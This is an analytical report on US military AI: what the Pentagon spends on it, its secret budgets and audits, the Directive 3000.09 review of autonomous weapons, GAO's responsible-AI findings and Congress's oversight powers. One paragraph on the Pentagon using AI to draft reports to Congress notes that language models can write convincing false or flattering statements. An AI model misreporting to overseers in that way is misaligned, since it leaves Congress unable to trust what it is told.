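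These searches depend on how each contract's description is worded. A contract for "data integration" may cover one of the military's most important AI systems without mentioning AI, while a company may put "AI" in the name of an ordinary database to impress investors. Secret contracts don't appear. These problems probably explain much of the gap between Fortune's $700 million and the roughly $2 billion that the Pentagon requested for AI in fiscal 2022 and 2023, although requests and contracts would not match exactly in any case.

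A contract's value also reveals little about what the supplier agreed to do. The Intercept (2026) had to obtain Pentagon contracts with AI companies from the government. In September 2026 it had one contract covering OpenAI's work on classified networks and was still waiting for equivalent documents from the other companies. A public record might show that the Pentagon bought a model but not whether it came with its usual safeguards.

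### The $75 billion estimate

The Brennan Center's figure comes from Ayoub's report, which combined budget documents, contract records and interviews. It estimates that AI-related costs for autonomous systems, surveillance and intelligence analysis "could surpass $75 billion". The programmes it goes on to name add up to exactly that amount:

| Programme | Billions of dollars | What the figure represents |
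|---|---|---|
| Golden Dome missile defence | 25 | Money Congress has provided |
| Augmented-reality headsets for soldiers | 22 | Contract ceiling |
| Palantir software for the Army | 10 | Contract ceiling |
| Air Force autonomous aircraft | 9 | Planned spending to 2029 |
| Commercial cloud computing | 9 | Contract ceiling |

A contract ceiling is the most the government may spend under a contract, and the government often spends far less. By the time of the report, the Army had committed $71 million of the $10 billion ceiling on its Palantir contract and $139 million on the headset contract, which it had moved from Microsoft to the weapons company Anduril. The Pentagon had awarded about $1 billion of cloud work. The ceilings of these three contracts total $41 billion, and the government had committed about 3% of that.

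Some contracts do come close to their ceilings. Special Operations Command had committed $906 million of a $968 million contract with Anduril for drone defences. But no one can tell from the ceiling alone which contracts will be fully used.

The $75 billion also includes the full cost of programmes that are only partly AI. Golden Dome, for example, is a plan to shoot down missiles, and most of its money will presumably pay for satellites, radars and interceptors. But the estimate also misses some AI spending, since it leaves out secret programmes and many ordinary uses of AI.

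A later Brennan Center explainer states the number more firmly than the evidence supports, saying that the Pentagon "has allocated at least some $75 billion to AI-driven programs since 2016". The report described what spending might reach, not money already set aside, and its contract tables support that wording much better.

Company revenue provides a rough check on these figures. In fiscal 2025, the two fastest-growing AI-focused firms, Palantir and Anduril, earned $903 million and $912 million from defence contracts, while Lockheed Martin earned $76 billion. Some of Lockheed's revenue pays for AI, but military AI in 2025 still seems to have been a much smaller business than the ceilings suggest.

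### What the Pentagon knows about its own AI

Outsiders need these methods because the Pentagon does not keep a complete list of its AI projects and their costs. Congress asked GAO to look into this, and GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reported on the Pentagon's first inventory, which left out classified activities. None of the Pentagon's nine AI strategies and plans fully described the money and other resources needed.

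The Pentagon agreed with all seven of GAO's recommendations and had carried out six by August 2026. For instance, it issued a common vocabulary for AI in 2023, and it gave the White House budget office a roadmap for recording the department's AI investments. The remaining recommendation is to define which parts of the department are responsible for what, and officials expect to finish that in April 2027, five years after the report. GAO closed the recommendation on the inventory because the Pentagon had produced a plan for compiling one, so a complete inventory may not exist yet.

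The number of Pentagon AI projects depends heavily on who counts them. GAO found 685 in the Pentagon's 2021 inventory, and Ayoub cites a report of more than 800 unclassified projects in 2023. But when GAO chose examples for its 2026 study of AI purchases, the Pentagon showed it a classified list of just over 200 "AI-related activities". The newer list may have grouped small projects together or had a different purpose, since the military is unlikely to have abandoned three quarters of its AI projects.

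For its 2026 study, GAO examined 13 AI purchases in depth at four agencies, including four purchases at the Pentagon, and read 44 contracts and agreements. It warned that this sample could not represent all federal AI purchases. Its main finding was that none of the agencies systematically recorded what they had learned from buying AI, such as which contract terms gave them rights to their data or allowed proper testing. GAO can see classified records that journalists can't, so its work is the best evidence on how well the Pentagon tracks its AI. But neither of the two reports gives a total for AI spending.

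### Three totals for fiscal 2027

Much of the reporting on the fiscal 2027 request used one of three figures: $54.6 billion for the Pentagon's drone office (DAWG), about $75 billion for drones and defences against them, and $102.5 billion for new technology and autonomy. Adding them gives $232 billion, which greatly overstates the amount requested because all three include the same $53.6 billion.

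| Part of the request | Billions of dollars | In the $54.6 billion? | In the $75 billion? | In the $102.5 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Drone Dominance" reconciliation money | 53.6 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DAWG's ordinary budget | 1.0 | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Munitions, counter-drone technology and advanced drones | 21.0 | No | Yes | No |
| Government-owned AI infrastructure | 46.0 | No | No | Yes |
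| Classified "AI-Enabled Deterrence" | 2.4 | No | No | Yes |
| "Pace Setting Projects" | 0.5 | No | No | Yes |

Counting each part once gives about $124 billion, but that includes missiles, shipping containers and jammers as well as AI. A narrower count could add the $48.9 billion labelled as AI to the $4.5 billion of software that lets drones work together. This gives $53.4 billion, but leaves out the AI inside each drone.

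The $75 billion comes from a press briefing described in DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). Jules Hurst, then the acting comptroller, said the Pentagon wanted $53.6 billion for "autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics" and another $21 billion for munitions, counter-drone technology and advanced systems. The budget overview includes $14.4 billion of counter-drone spending in the first amount, although Hurst's description could reasonably be taken to mean that all such spending was in the second.

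Hurst also said the armed services would carry out many of DAWG's programmes. An analyst who added DAWG's budget to the services' later spending on drones could therefore count the same drone twice.

By the Pentagon's figures, the $75 billion is about four and a half times the $16.5 billion it sought for autonomous systems and counter-drone defences in fiscal 2026. The two figures may not be comparable, because the newer one includes $13.5 billion for supply sites, containers and transport, and the older one may not have covered similar items.

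DAWG's $54.6 billion is 3.6% of the $1.5 trillion defence request, so a published claim that it would take 15% of the defence budget is wrong. The $1.5 trillion includes work outside the Pentagon, such as nuclear weapons programmes at the Department of Energy. DAWG's share of the Pentagon's own $1.45 trillion is 3.8%. The 15% figure may come from dividing by the wrong total, because DAWG's reconciliation money is 15% of the $350 billion reconciliation request. DAWG would also make up 16% of all the research money requested.

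The Congressional Research Service's report also gives a figure of $102.2 billion, which is the request for aircraft of all kinds, including bombers and helicopters. Its closeness to the $102.5 billion is a coincidence.

### Money whose purpose is secret

The Pentagon publishes a total for classified research, which was $35.3 billion in fiscal 2025 and $37.2 billion in fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2027 it has requested $58.7 billion, which is 58% more than the year before and about a sixth of all the research money requested. The public tables break the total down only by armed service or agency and by stage of research, so AI's share could be anything from almost none to most of it.

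The classified total excludes the $2.4 billion for "AI-Enabled Deterrence", which has its own public line although its details are classified. That money would come through reconciliation, while all the money in the classified total comes from the ordinary budget. The classified procurement budget is separate from both. The government can therefore publish a programme's name and cost while hiding what it does, or publish only a sum that covers many programmes.

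Congress can change what the President requests for classified programmes, but it does not publish those changes. The statement that the Senate Appropriations Committee published with the fiscal 2026 defence act lists changes to ordinary programmes, but refers readers to a classified annex for classified ones.

The most protected work takes place in special access programmes, which have tighter rules than ordinary secret or top secret work. Even people with a high security clearance need an official's approval before they can see a particular programme. The Pentagon admits that some of these programmes exist and may publish their costs. It denies or does not confirm that others exist, and it may put the money for them in a budget line with no visible connection to the programme.

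By law, the Secretary of Defense must report to the defence committees each year on special access programmes, including how much money the Pentagon wants for them. The Secretary can limit reports on the most sensitive programmes to the eight committee leaders mentioned earlier, who may have no technical expert they are allowed to ask.

The published requests for the two intelligence programmes add up to $131.9 billion for fiscal 2027. After each fiscal year ends, the government also publishes how much Congress provided, which for fiscal 2024 was $76.5 billion for the national programme and $29.8 billion for the military one.

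These totals show whether intelligence spending is growing, but almost nothing about what the agencies buy. More detail emerged in 2013, when the Washington Post published parts of a secret budget summary that Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, had leaked. It showed that the CIA had requested $14.7 billion and the National Security Agency $10.8 billion, and it described some of their main activities. The government has never published anything comparable for current spending, so outsiders cannot tell whether AI accounts for 1% of the intelligence budget or 20%.

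There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. If China knew how much the United States spent on a system for finding submarines, it could guess how advanced the system was and start working on a defence. But a yearly total for AI spending across all the intelligence agencies would help voters see how quickly these agencies were automating, and an enemy probably could not use it to defeat a particular system.

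### What the Pentagon's audit can show

Independent auditors examine the Pentagon's accounts every year. The audit for fiscal 2025, published in December 2025, ended in a "disclaimer of opinion" for the eighth year in a row, meaning the auditors could not get enough reliable evidence to judge whether the accounts were right. The Pentagon has over $4 trillion in assets, and the auditors found 26 serious weaknesses in how it keeps its records. For instance, it could not properly account for a worldwide pool of spare parts for the F-35 fighter.

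Much of the Pentagon's difficulty in passing its audit comes from old computer systems that do not share data and from equipment with missing paperwork. A disclaimer means that auditors could not get enough evidence to give an opinion on the accounts, which is not evidence that anyone has stolen money or secretly built a weapon. Parts of the department pass, including the Marine Corps, which received its first clean opinion for fiscal 2023. The law requires the whole Pentagon to pass by the end of 2028.

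Poor records make hidden spending easier, because an unexplained payment stands out less among thousands of others. But passing the audit would reveal little about the Pentagon's AI. Auditors check whether the accounts correctly state what the Pentagon owns, owes and has spent. The accounts have no separate category for AI, and auditors do not judge whether an AI weapon is safe or whether Congress would have approved of it, so a dangerous programme could pass if its spending were recorded correctly.

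A federal accounting standard adopted in 2018 also allows agencies to change their published accounts to protect classified information, for example by moving secret spending into another organisation's figures. Readers therefore cannot be sure where the money went, even if auditors have approved the accounts. Inspectors with the right clearances, such as those at GAO, are much better placed to find a hidden AI programme.

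### What other countries spend

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) publishes the most widely used comparison of military budgets. It estimated that the world spent $2.72 trillion on its armed forces in 2024, including $997 billion by the United States, $314 billion by China and $149 billion by Russia. SIPRI uses open sources, mainly government budgets, and tries to apply one definition of military spending to every country. The definition includes pensions, military research and paramilitary forces trained for war. SIPRI converts the figures into dollars at market exchange rates.

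SIPRI estimates each country's total military spending, but not how much of it goes to AI. A country's total is an upper limit on its military AI spending, but is far too high to be much use.

China announced a defence budget of about $230 billion for 2024. SIPRI's estimate is higher because it includes items that China funds outside this budget, such as the People's Armed Police and part of its military research. SIPRI has to estimate some of these from incomplete data. When it revised its method in 2021, its estimate for 2019 fell from $261 billion to $240 billion. The Pentagon put China's 2024 spending at $330 billion to $450 billion.

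Mackenzie Eaglen of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, estimated China's military spending in 2022 at $711 billion, largely by adjusting for lower prices and wages in China. Adjusting soldiers' pay this way is reasonable, because a dollar buys more of a Chinese soldier's time than an American soldier's. The adjustment works badly for AI, because advanced chips cost at least as much in China as in the United States, and American export controls make the best ones hard to buy.

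The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, has tried to measure China's military AI spending directly. Its first attempt, *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (2019), used budget documents and assumptions about how much of each research programme went to AI. It estimated that China spent between $300 million and $2.7 billion on defence AI research in 2018. The range is wide because the documents revealed so little.

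CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* (2021) used purchasing records that the Chinese armed forces and state-owned defence companies published in 2020. It identified 343 contracts for AI-related equipment and estimated from them that the armed forces spent more than $1.6 billion a year on such equipment. This evidence is stronger because it comes from actual purchases, and the records also show what the military was buying, including uncrewed vehicles and tools for analysing intelligence.

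The Pentagon's AI requests at the time were a little under $1 billion a year, but this does not show that China was spending more, because CSET's figure covers equipment with AI in it, while the Pentagon's left out most drones. CSET also could not see secret purchases or work that state-owned companies did without a published contract. The study is also old, as it describes purchases made two years before ChatGPT came out.

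Estimates for Russia are probably less reliable, because roughly a third of its federal budget is classified. Claims that one country is outspending another on military AI therefore deserve a lot of suspicion, especially when they come from someone seeking a bigger budget.

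## How the military reviews AI weapons before using them

After Congress has paid for an AI weapon and a company has built it, the Pentagon must still decide whether soldiers may use it. The main rules for that decision are in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. The directive requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons, in addition to the usual approvals for a new weapon.

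### An imaginary drone

Suppose the Army wants a small armed drone for places where the enemy jams radio signals. A soldier marks out a valley on a map, launches the drone and loses contact with it. The drone searches the valley for up to an hour, compares the vehicles it sees with stored images of enemy tanks, and attacks the first match.

This drone is an autonomous weapon because it picks the tank itself. The Army could not avoid the review by arguing that the soldier had chosen "tanks" as the target, because under the directive choosing a type of tank does not count as selecting a target.

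Engineers can do a lot of work before anyone reviews it. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, told reporters in 2023 that the directive does not apply to science and technology work, according to Breaking Defense. That work includes laboratory research, early prototypes and field experiments. The first review comes before "formal development", which for a smaller programme starts after engineers have settled a preliminary design. By then the Army may have spent years on the drone, which probably makes rejecting it harder.

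### Weapons that skip the senior review

The directive exempts four kinds of weapon. The examples in the table are illustrations.

| Exempt weapon | Example |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode intended for autonomous use | A missile that homes in on an aircraft the pilot has chosen |
| Supervised local defences for bases, or for vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks | A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles |
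| Supervised defences for uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations | A gun that protects an uncrewed boat from drones |
| Non-lethal weapons that disable objects without physical force | A jammer that cuts a drone's radio link |

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, but autonomous weapons can be exempt only when they attack objects. An autonomous gun that fires at people therefore needs the review even if it is guarding a base.

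The imaginary drone does not qualify for any of these exemptions. It attacks enemy vehicles instead of defending something, and it is not supervised, since nobody can stop it after launch. But if the Army redesigned it so that a soldier approved each target by radio, it would count as semi-autonomous. That exemption depends on how the Army intends to use the drone, so it would apply even if the software could be adapted to choose targets alone. Commanders would need approval to switch the drone to autonomous use.

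Programmes are supposed to document why they are exempt from the review, and they can ask a Pentagon working group for advice. But Human Rights Watch complained in 2023 that it was unclear who decides whether a weapon needs it.

### Two rounds of approval

Three officials must approve the drone before formal development, and three must approve it again before the Army fields it, which means making it available for real operations. At each stage, any one of the three can stop it.

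| | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgement | The design allows for it | Tests and training have demonstrated it |
| Limits on an attack | The design keeps to the intended time and area, and accounts for risks to non-targets | Operators understand the limits and can switch functions on and off |
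| Testing | Plans are in place | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions |
| Faults | The design makes failures less likely and less harmful | Protections and monitoring are in place, and engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| AI principles | Plans are in place to follow them | The weapon's use will follow them |
| Law | Lawyers have done a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed their review |

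At the first review, the Army would have to explain what the drone does if the hour runs out or the wind blows it out of the valley. In either case, the directive requires a weapon to end the attack or request more instructions from its operator. This drone has no radio contact, so it would have to end the attack.

At the second review, officials would expect test results. For instance, soldiers might have launched the drone against a team that used decoys and parked school buses next to tanks. A drone that failed to tell the tanks from the buses and decoys would presumably go back to the engineers.

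The second review applies however the Pentagon bought the weapon, even if it used the "other transaction agreements" that let officials skip most purchasing rules. The review also covers prototypes sent into real operations.

### Waivers and software updates

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The directive does not define "urgent" or set an expiry date for a waiver. Even with a waiver, the military must still test the weapon and have lawyers examine it. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service.

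Software updates are harder to handle, because engineers can change an AI model far more often than they can change a missile. The Army would need new approvals if it substantially changed the drone's algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets, or if it expected the enemy to respond very differently. Retraining the drone to target lorries in a city would surely need new approvals, though a slight improvement to its tank detector probably would not. But many small updates could add up to a very different weapon without any of them triggering a new review.

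Outsiders cannot tell how often these reviews happen. In 2019, the Congressional Research Service found that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review, according to Human Rights Watch. When campaigners asked again in January 2023, a Pentagon official would not comment on individual weapons.

### A weapon that obeys too well

The directive is largely about preventing "unintended engagements", meaning attacks that the commander or operator did not intend. That makes sense on a battlefield, but in a coup the danger is that the weapon does what its commander intends.

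Neither set of checks covers how many people would have to cooperate before the weapon could be used, or whether one official could command thousands of these weapons. The legal review includes domestic law as well as the law of war, so a lawyer could raise the problem. Protection against tampering would also make it harder for an outsider to seize control. But a swarm that perfectly carried out one general's orders could probably pass both sets of checks.

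All the officials who approve these weapons work under the Secretary of Defense and the President, so they are unlikely to block a weapon that both men badly want. One of the officials, Emil Michael, also has a job that gives him a reason to approve them. He is the under secretary for research and engineering and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and the head of its AI office now reports to him. His office also oversees much of the early testing. He may well be careful, but the directive would offer more protection if someone outside his chain of command did the technical checking.

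The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress, but a Senate plan would remove that option by putting the review into law.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Under the directive, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service, this means broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon. The directive does not require a person to approve each shot.

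Officials have blurred this distinction. A defence official claimed that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. In military usage, a human "in the loop" selects the targets, which the directive does not require. The official's statement is true only if "in the loop" also covers someone who launches a weapon and then loses contact with it, like the soldier in the imaginary drone example.

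The US government called "appropriate" a flexible term in a 2018 paper, because the right amount of human judgement varies with the weapon and the situation. For example, a ship's crew may have only seconds to stop a missile, and requiring a person to approve every shot could get them killed.

Critics find the phrase vague because it sets no minimum. A commander could send our drone into an empty desert valley for ten minutes or into a populated one for a week. The directive requires the drone to stay within the time and area the commander intends, but does not cap either. Many campaigners instead want a requirement for "meaningful human control", which is also open to interpretation but would at least draw attention to how much control a person has over an attack once it begins.

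The directive could keep the flexibility for defending ships and still set firmer limits for weapons that search for targets, such as a maximum search area or a ban on targeting people. The 2023 revision did not do this. Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, thought the revision was meant to help bring such weapons into service. Horowitz played down the changes as minor clarifications and said the Pentagon had revised the directive because its rules require it to reissue, update or cancel every directive after ten years.

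### The missing update

On 19 May 2026 a Senate subcommittee questioned Michael about the directive. The subcommittee's chair, the Republican Joni Ernst, said the Pentagon was combining AI targeting with autonomous weapons at a pace the directive "was not designed to contemplate", Military Times reported. She pointed to the huge increase requested for the Pentagon's drone office, DAWG.

Ernst asked if the Pentagon had formally reviewed whether its rules were keeping up. Michael replied, as quoted by The Cipher Brief, that the policy "absolutely needs updating", partly because of lessons from the war with Iran. He did not mention a formal review. He wanted rules that distinguish between levels of risk and expected them to change more often. One of his examples was a satellite-based interceptor that would have to hit a Chinese missile within 90 seconds of its launch, leaving very little time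 for a person to approve the shot.

The subcommittee's senior Democrat, Elissa Slotkin, said that Congress should set some limits and that a private company should not get to decide the rules.

Just over two weeks later, the President ordered an update in a memorandum called NSPM-11. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to make the update and required a review every year afterwards, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline passed on 3 September, but as of early December the 2023 text still appeared to be the latest public version.

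The Pentagon may have finished an update without announcing it. If so, some members of Congress would know, because the law requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive and to explain its reasons.

The update could widen the review or weaken it. CSIS wants the Pentagon to treat the whole "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system, which would presumably bring targeting software such as Maven under the directive. Tan argues for updating the directive's definitions without replacing them. An update could also remove approvals to save time, and the yearly reviews would give officials a regular chance to do so.

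### The targeting doctrine

The Pentagon has already revised another important document, its doctrine on how American forces choose targets, without announcing it. It approved the new version in April 2026, but this became public only in June, when Bloomberg reported it in an article that NDTV republished as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

The doctrine's new chapter on the future predicts a move from systems in which a person starts each action to ones in which AI starts it and a person monitors. It says the speed of war and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", but this prediction does not approve any particular weapon. The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI and keeps commanders responsible for following the law of war. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them.

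A Pentagon official responded that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. That could be true today without contradicting the doctrine, which describes future systems. The document is not classified, but the newest public version dates from 2018, so outsiders can't check the current wording.

### Independent testing

Senior officials depend on test results, so testers need to be willing to report bad results. Developmental testing helps engineers find faults and check that a weapon matches its design. Later, in operational testing, ordinary troops use the weapon in realistic conditions, ideally against people trying to defeat it.

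Congress created a separate office for operational testing in 1983 because it did not trust the armed services to judge their own weapons. The office's head, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, reports to Congress as well as to the Secretary of Defense. Under the directive, the office sets standards for testing autonomous weapons and approves the test plans for major programmes. It approves plans for smaller programmes only if officials have placed them under its oversight. A cheap drone might therefore be tested only by the service that wants to buy it.

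In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size. He argued that some of its work duplicated testing elsewhere and slowed weapons programmes. Some duplication may have existed, but a smaller office will struggle to examine many new autonomous weapons, and the services have a stronger interest than the office in seeing their weapons pass.

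AI weapons need a lot of testing. Suppose the Army wants to be 95% confident that its drone picks the wrong target less than once in a thousand attacks. It would need about 3,000 test attacks without a mistake, because a drone with an error rate of one in a thousand would have a 5% chance of passing that test (0.999^3,000). Simulations can supply most of the attacks, but only if simulated tanks and buses look enough like real ones. A major software update could mean repeating the tests.

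In December 2025, GAO found that the Pentagon policies it examined did not describe specific processes for applying leading practices to testing, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025).

### What GAO found in October 2026

The Pentagon also has rules for all its AI. In 2020 it adopted five ethical principles: AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" includes being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. In 2021 a memo added six "responsible AI" tenets for putting such principles into practice, covering governance, the trust of the troops who use AI, the whole life of a product, requirements, cooperation with allies and others, and the workforce.

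GAO published an audit of this work on 14 October 2026. It surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each, out of more than 300 projects. They included tools for identifying targets automatically and processing surveillance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR article, gives the main answers:

| Answer from the officials surveyed | Number out of ten |
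|---|---|
| Had identified risks in using the project in operations | 6 |
| The project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets | 4 |
| Did not know if anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment | 3 |

The six teams that identified risks may be the more careful ones, since almost any military tool has some. The other two results are more worrying. Monitoring matters because an enemy will change its tactics after seeing a weapon in use, and the weapon may then make mistakes that no test revealed.

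These numbers aren't enough to estimate how many of the 300 projects have the same problems. GAO didn't choose the ten projects at random, some were at an early stage, and officials were describing their own work. Even in a random sample, four out of ten would be consistent with a rate of anywhere from about 12% to 74% across all projects. But the audit does show that some Pentagon projects have these problems, which officials had little reason to invent.

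Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, said that the tenets come from a memo and are not a formal instruction. Nobody has to cancel a project that ignores them. The weapons directive is stricter, since it requires AI weapons to be consistent with the ethical principles and the Pentagon's responsible AI strategy. But 29 of the 64 efforts in that strategy were still incomplete in April 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Officials reviewing the imaginary drone would therefore have to check it against a strategy the Pentagon has only about half completed.

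The Pentagon also has few people to do the work. Its Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and officials did not expect to fill the rest while the AI office was reorganising. A council meant to coordinate responsible AI across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reported that such a gap could leave problems unresolved, such as offices interpreting the guidance differently.

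GAO recommended a formal charter for the council and action on the division's staffing. The Pentagon agreed but had done neither by 22 October, only eight days after the report came out. It has had longer to act on an older recommendation, to set a timeline for working out who belongs to the AI workforce. By September 2025 it had sent GAO no update since a plan from August 2024. In October 2026 GAO asked Congress to consider ordering the department to act.

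### 13,000 targets in 38 days

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, told a House subcommittee in May 2026 that AI had helped American forces strike over 13,000 targets in 38 days during the campaign against Iran. "What once took days now takes seconds," he said, according to IANS's *AI arms race drives Pentagon overhaul*.

The Pentagon's own figure of 13,000 targets works out to about 340 a day, or one every four minutes. Even if staff had picked the wrong target only once in a thousand times, they would have made 13 mistakes. The figure does not show how many of the targets AI found, how long officers spent checking them or how many strikes went wrong. An air force can also hit thousands of targets without AI if it has enough aircraft and analysts.

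These seconds are not comparable to the months or years a weapon may take to get through the Pentagon, because the senior review approves a type of weapon once, and troops can then use it thousands of times without asking again. The directive sets no deadline for the review, and there seem to be no public figures on how long one takes. Maven apparently does not need one. Fast targeting in Iran is therefore poor evidence that the review is too slow. It does suggest that the Pentagon should check targeting software before a war, because there will be little time to do it during one.

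### Does slow approval cost lives?

Hegseth argued in January 2026 that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". In October he ordered faster work on defences against drones, and a spokesperson said the task force responsible would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). In November he issued a corrected version of his guidance, meant to shorten the approvals for buying and fielding these defences (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

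Slow decisions can kill soldiers. In February 2005 Marine commanders in Iraq urgently asked for 1,169 vehicles built to survive roadside bombs, which were killing more American troops than any other weapon. The Pentagon did not make such vehicles a top priority until 2007. The delay happened because officials were reluctant to spend so much on vehicles they might not need after the war, not because of a safety review.

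Weapons that fire too readily have also killed troops on their own side. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. A Pentagon science panel later found that the batteries worked largely automatically and that their operators had been trained to trust the software. Supervised defensive systems like Patriot can now qualify for an exemption from the senior review.

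A review is worth its delay if it is likely enough to catch a serious fault. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new defence would save two lives a month and a review takes three months, so six people die who would have been saved without the delay. If the reviewers are looking for a fault that would kill 100 people, the review saves lives overall if it has more than a 6% chance of finding and fixing that fault. A long review would be hard to justify for a system that only jams drones, because the chance of it killing so many people is tiny, but could easily be justified for a drone that hunts vehicles near towns.

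The directive already makes roughly this distinction. Most drone defences supervised by an operator do not need the senior review, so removing that review would do little to speed them up. In an emergency, the Deputy Secretary can waive the review for other weapons. The Pentagon's argument is therefore strongest when applied to the ordinary process of buying and approving equipment, and quite weak when applied to the senior review of weapons that choose their own targets.

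Cutting the staff who check AI could even slow approvals. GAO says responsible AI practices are supposed to help the Pentagon adopt AI faster, and four parts of the department told it that more collaboration could have eased problems they had during the council's break. If the Pentagon wants to show that the senior review leads to deaths, it could start by giving Congress the dates each weapon entered and left the review, along with any attacks during the wait that the weapon could have stopped.

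## What Congress can require, refuse or find out

Congress can require the Pentagon by law to provide those dates, and it can withhold money until they arrive. It can also question officials in public, send in auditors or refuse to fund a weapon. How well these powers work depends on what Congress can find out, and most of what it knows about military AI comes from the Pentagon.

### Refusing money

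In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began Total Information Awareness, a project to search enormous collections of private records, such as travel bookings and card payments, for signs of terrorist plots. Early in 2003 Congress demanded a report on the project and barred the Pentagon from using it on Americans without further approval. DARPA delivered the report and renamed the project Terrorism Information Awareness. Congress ended the project's funding that September.

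Congress closed the programme the public knew about but kept paying for some of its technology. The law let work continue on certain foreign intelligence tools described in its classified annex. In 2006 the journalist Shane Harris reported in *National Journal* that parts of the project had moved to a research office at the National Security Agency under new names.

Congress also holds back money when it fails to agree on a full-year budget, and it began fiscal 2027 without one. The stopgap laws passed instead are a crude way to control AI, because they block new safety programmes as well as new weapons.

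### Attaching conditions

Congress can provide money but withhold some of it until officials meet a condition. The Senate's NDAA for fiscal 2027, reproduced on the legislation-tracking site Bill Sponsor as *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), would do this in several places. It would limit spending on Alpha-1 Development Activities, the budget line for the Pentagon's AI "Pace Setting Projects", and would put two separate limits on travel money for the office of Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes another section that would withhold travel money until the Secretary of Defense reports on how the Pentagon buys software.

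This penalty is mild because officials can manage without a few trips. Withholding a programme's own money is a stronger penalty, but it can delay a weapon that Congress wants. Officials may also satisfy a condition with a report that contains very little information.

### Writing binding rules

Congress can ban a practice outright. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* describes a defence policy bill that reserved missile defence for federal employees and the armed forces, apparently to stop companies from owning the system and renting it to the Pentagon. The bill did not restrict the same business model for surveillance and targeting software.

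A rule also needs someone to enforce it. Courts seldom let members of Congress sue the executive branch for ignoring a law, and a person harmed by a secret system may never find out that it exists.

### Asking for reports

According to the Institute for Law & AI, the fiscal 2026 NDAA ordered senior Pentagon officials to form an AI Futures Steering Committee and make policy on the risks of advanced AI, including AGI. The act also ordered a standard method for assessing the AI models the Pentagon uses. ARI, an advocacy group that lobbied on the bill, argues in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* that oversight cannot be ad hoc once AI is this common in defence work.

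Required reports can arrive late, contain little useful information or go unread. Both chambers now want fewer of them. The House version would abolish roughly 40 reporting requirements, by Field's count, and the Senate version would repeal dozens of older provisions. If Congress keeps the useful reports, they might get more attention once there are fewer to read.

Michael reportedly said in June 2026 that the Pentagon was using AI to draft reports to Congress. This might get reports to Congress sooner, and careful officials can correct the drafts. But language models can write convincing false statements, and the officials checking a draft may prefer a flattering account. Writing a report themselves can also help officials find problems, such as a safety flaw they notice while trying to explain why a weapon is safe.

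The Senate bill has a section on sourcing requirements for AI outputs. If that section covers these reports, congressional staff could trace a claim to the record it is based on.

### Hearings and audits

Officials may admit things at hearings that they would not put in a report, as when Michael said in May 2026 that the weapons directive needed updating. Committees can compel testimony by subpoena, but the majority party usually decides whether to issue one. If an official ignores a subpoena, the Justice Department, which is part of the executive branch, decides whether to prosecute.

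GAO audits avoid some of these problems. GAO staff can see classified records and accept requests from the senior members of both parties on a committee, so the minority can request audits too. GAO's October 2026 audit of responsible AI found problems that the Pentagon had not publicised. But GAO can only recommend changes. The Senate bill would also repeal a requirement for GAO to assess missile defence purchases, just as the Pentagon starts spending heavily on Golden Dome. GAO could still review those purchases if a committee asked.

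### The Senate committee's framework

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the NDAA on 10 June 2026 and included rules for autonomous weapons and military AI. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) gives the main requirements. The systems would have to:

- let human operators supervise them, and give those operators adequate data to do it
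- include a way to intervene or end an attack
- include fail-safes that let a person take manual control
- keep records of the data and logic used to select targets
- operate in line with international law, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy
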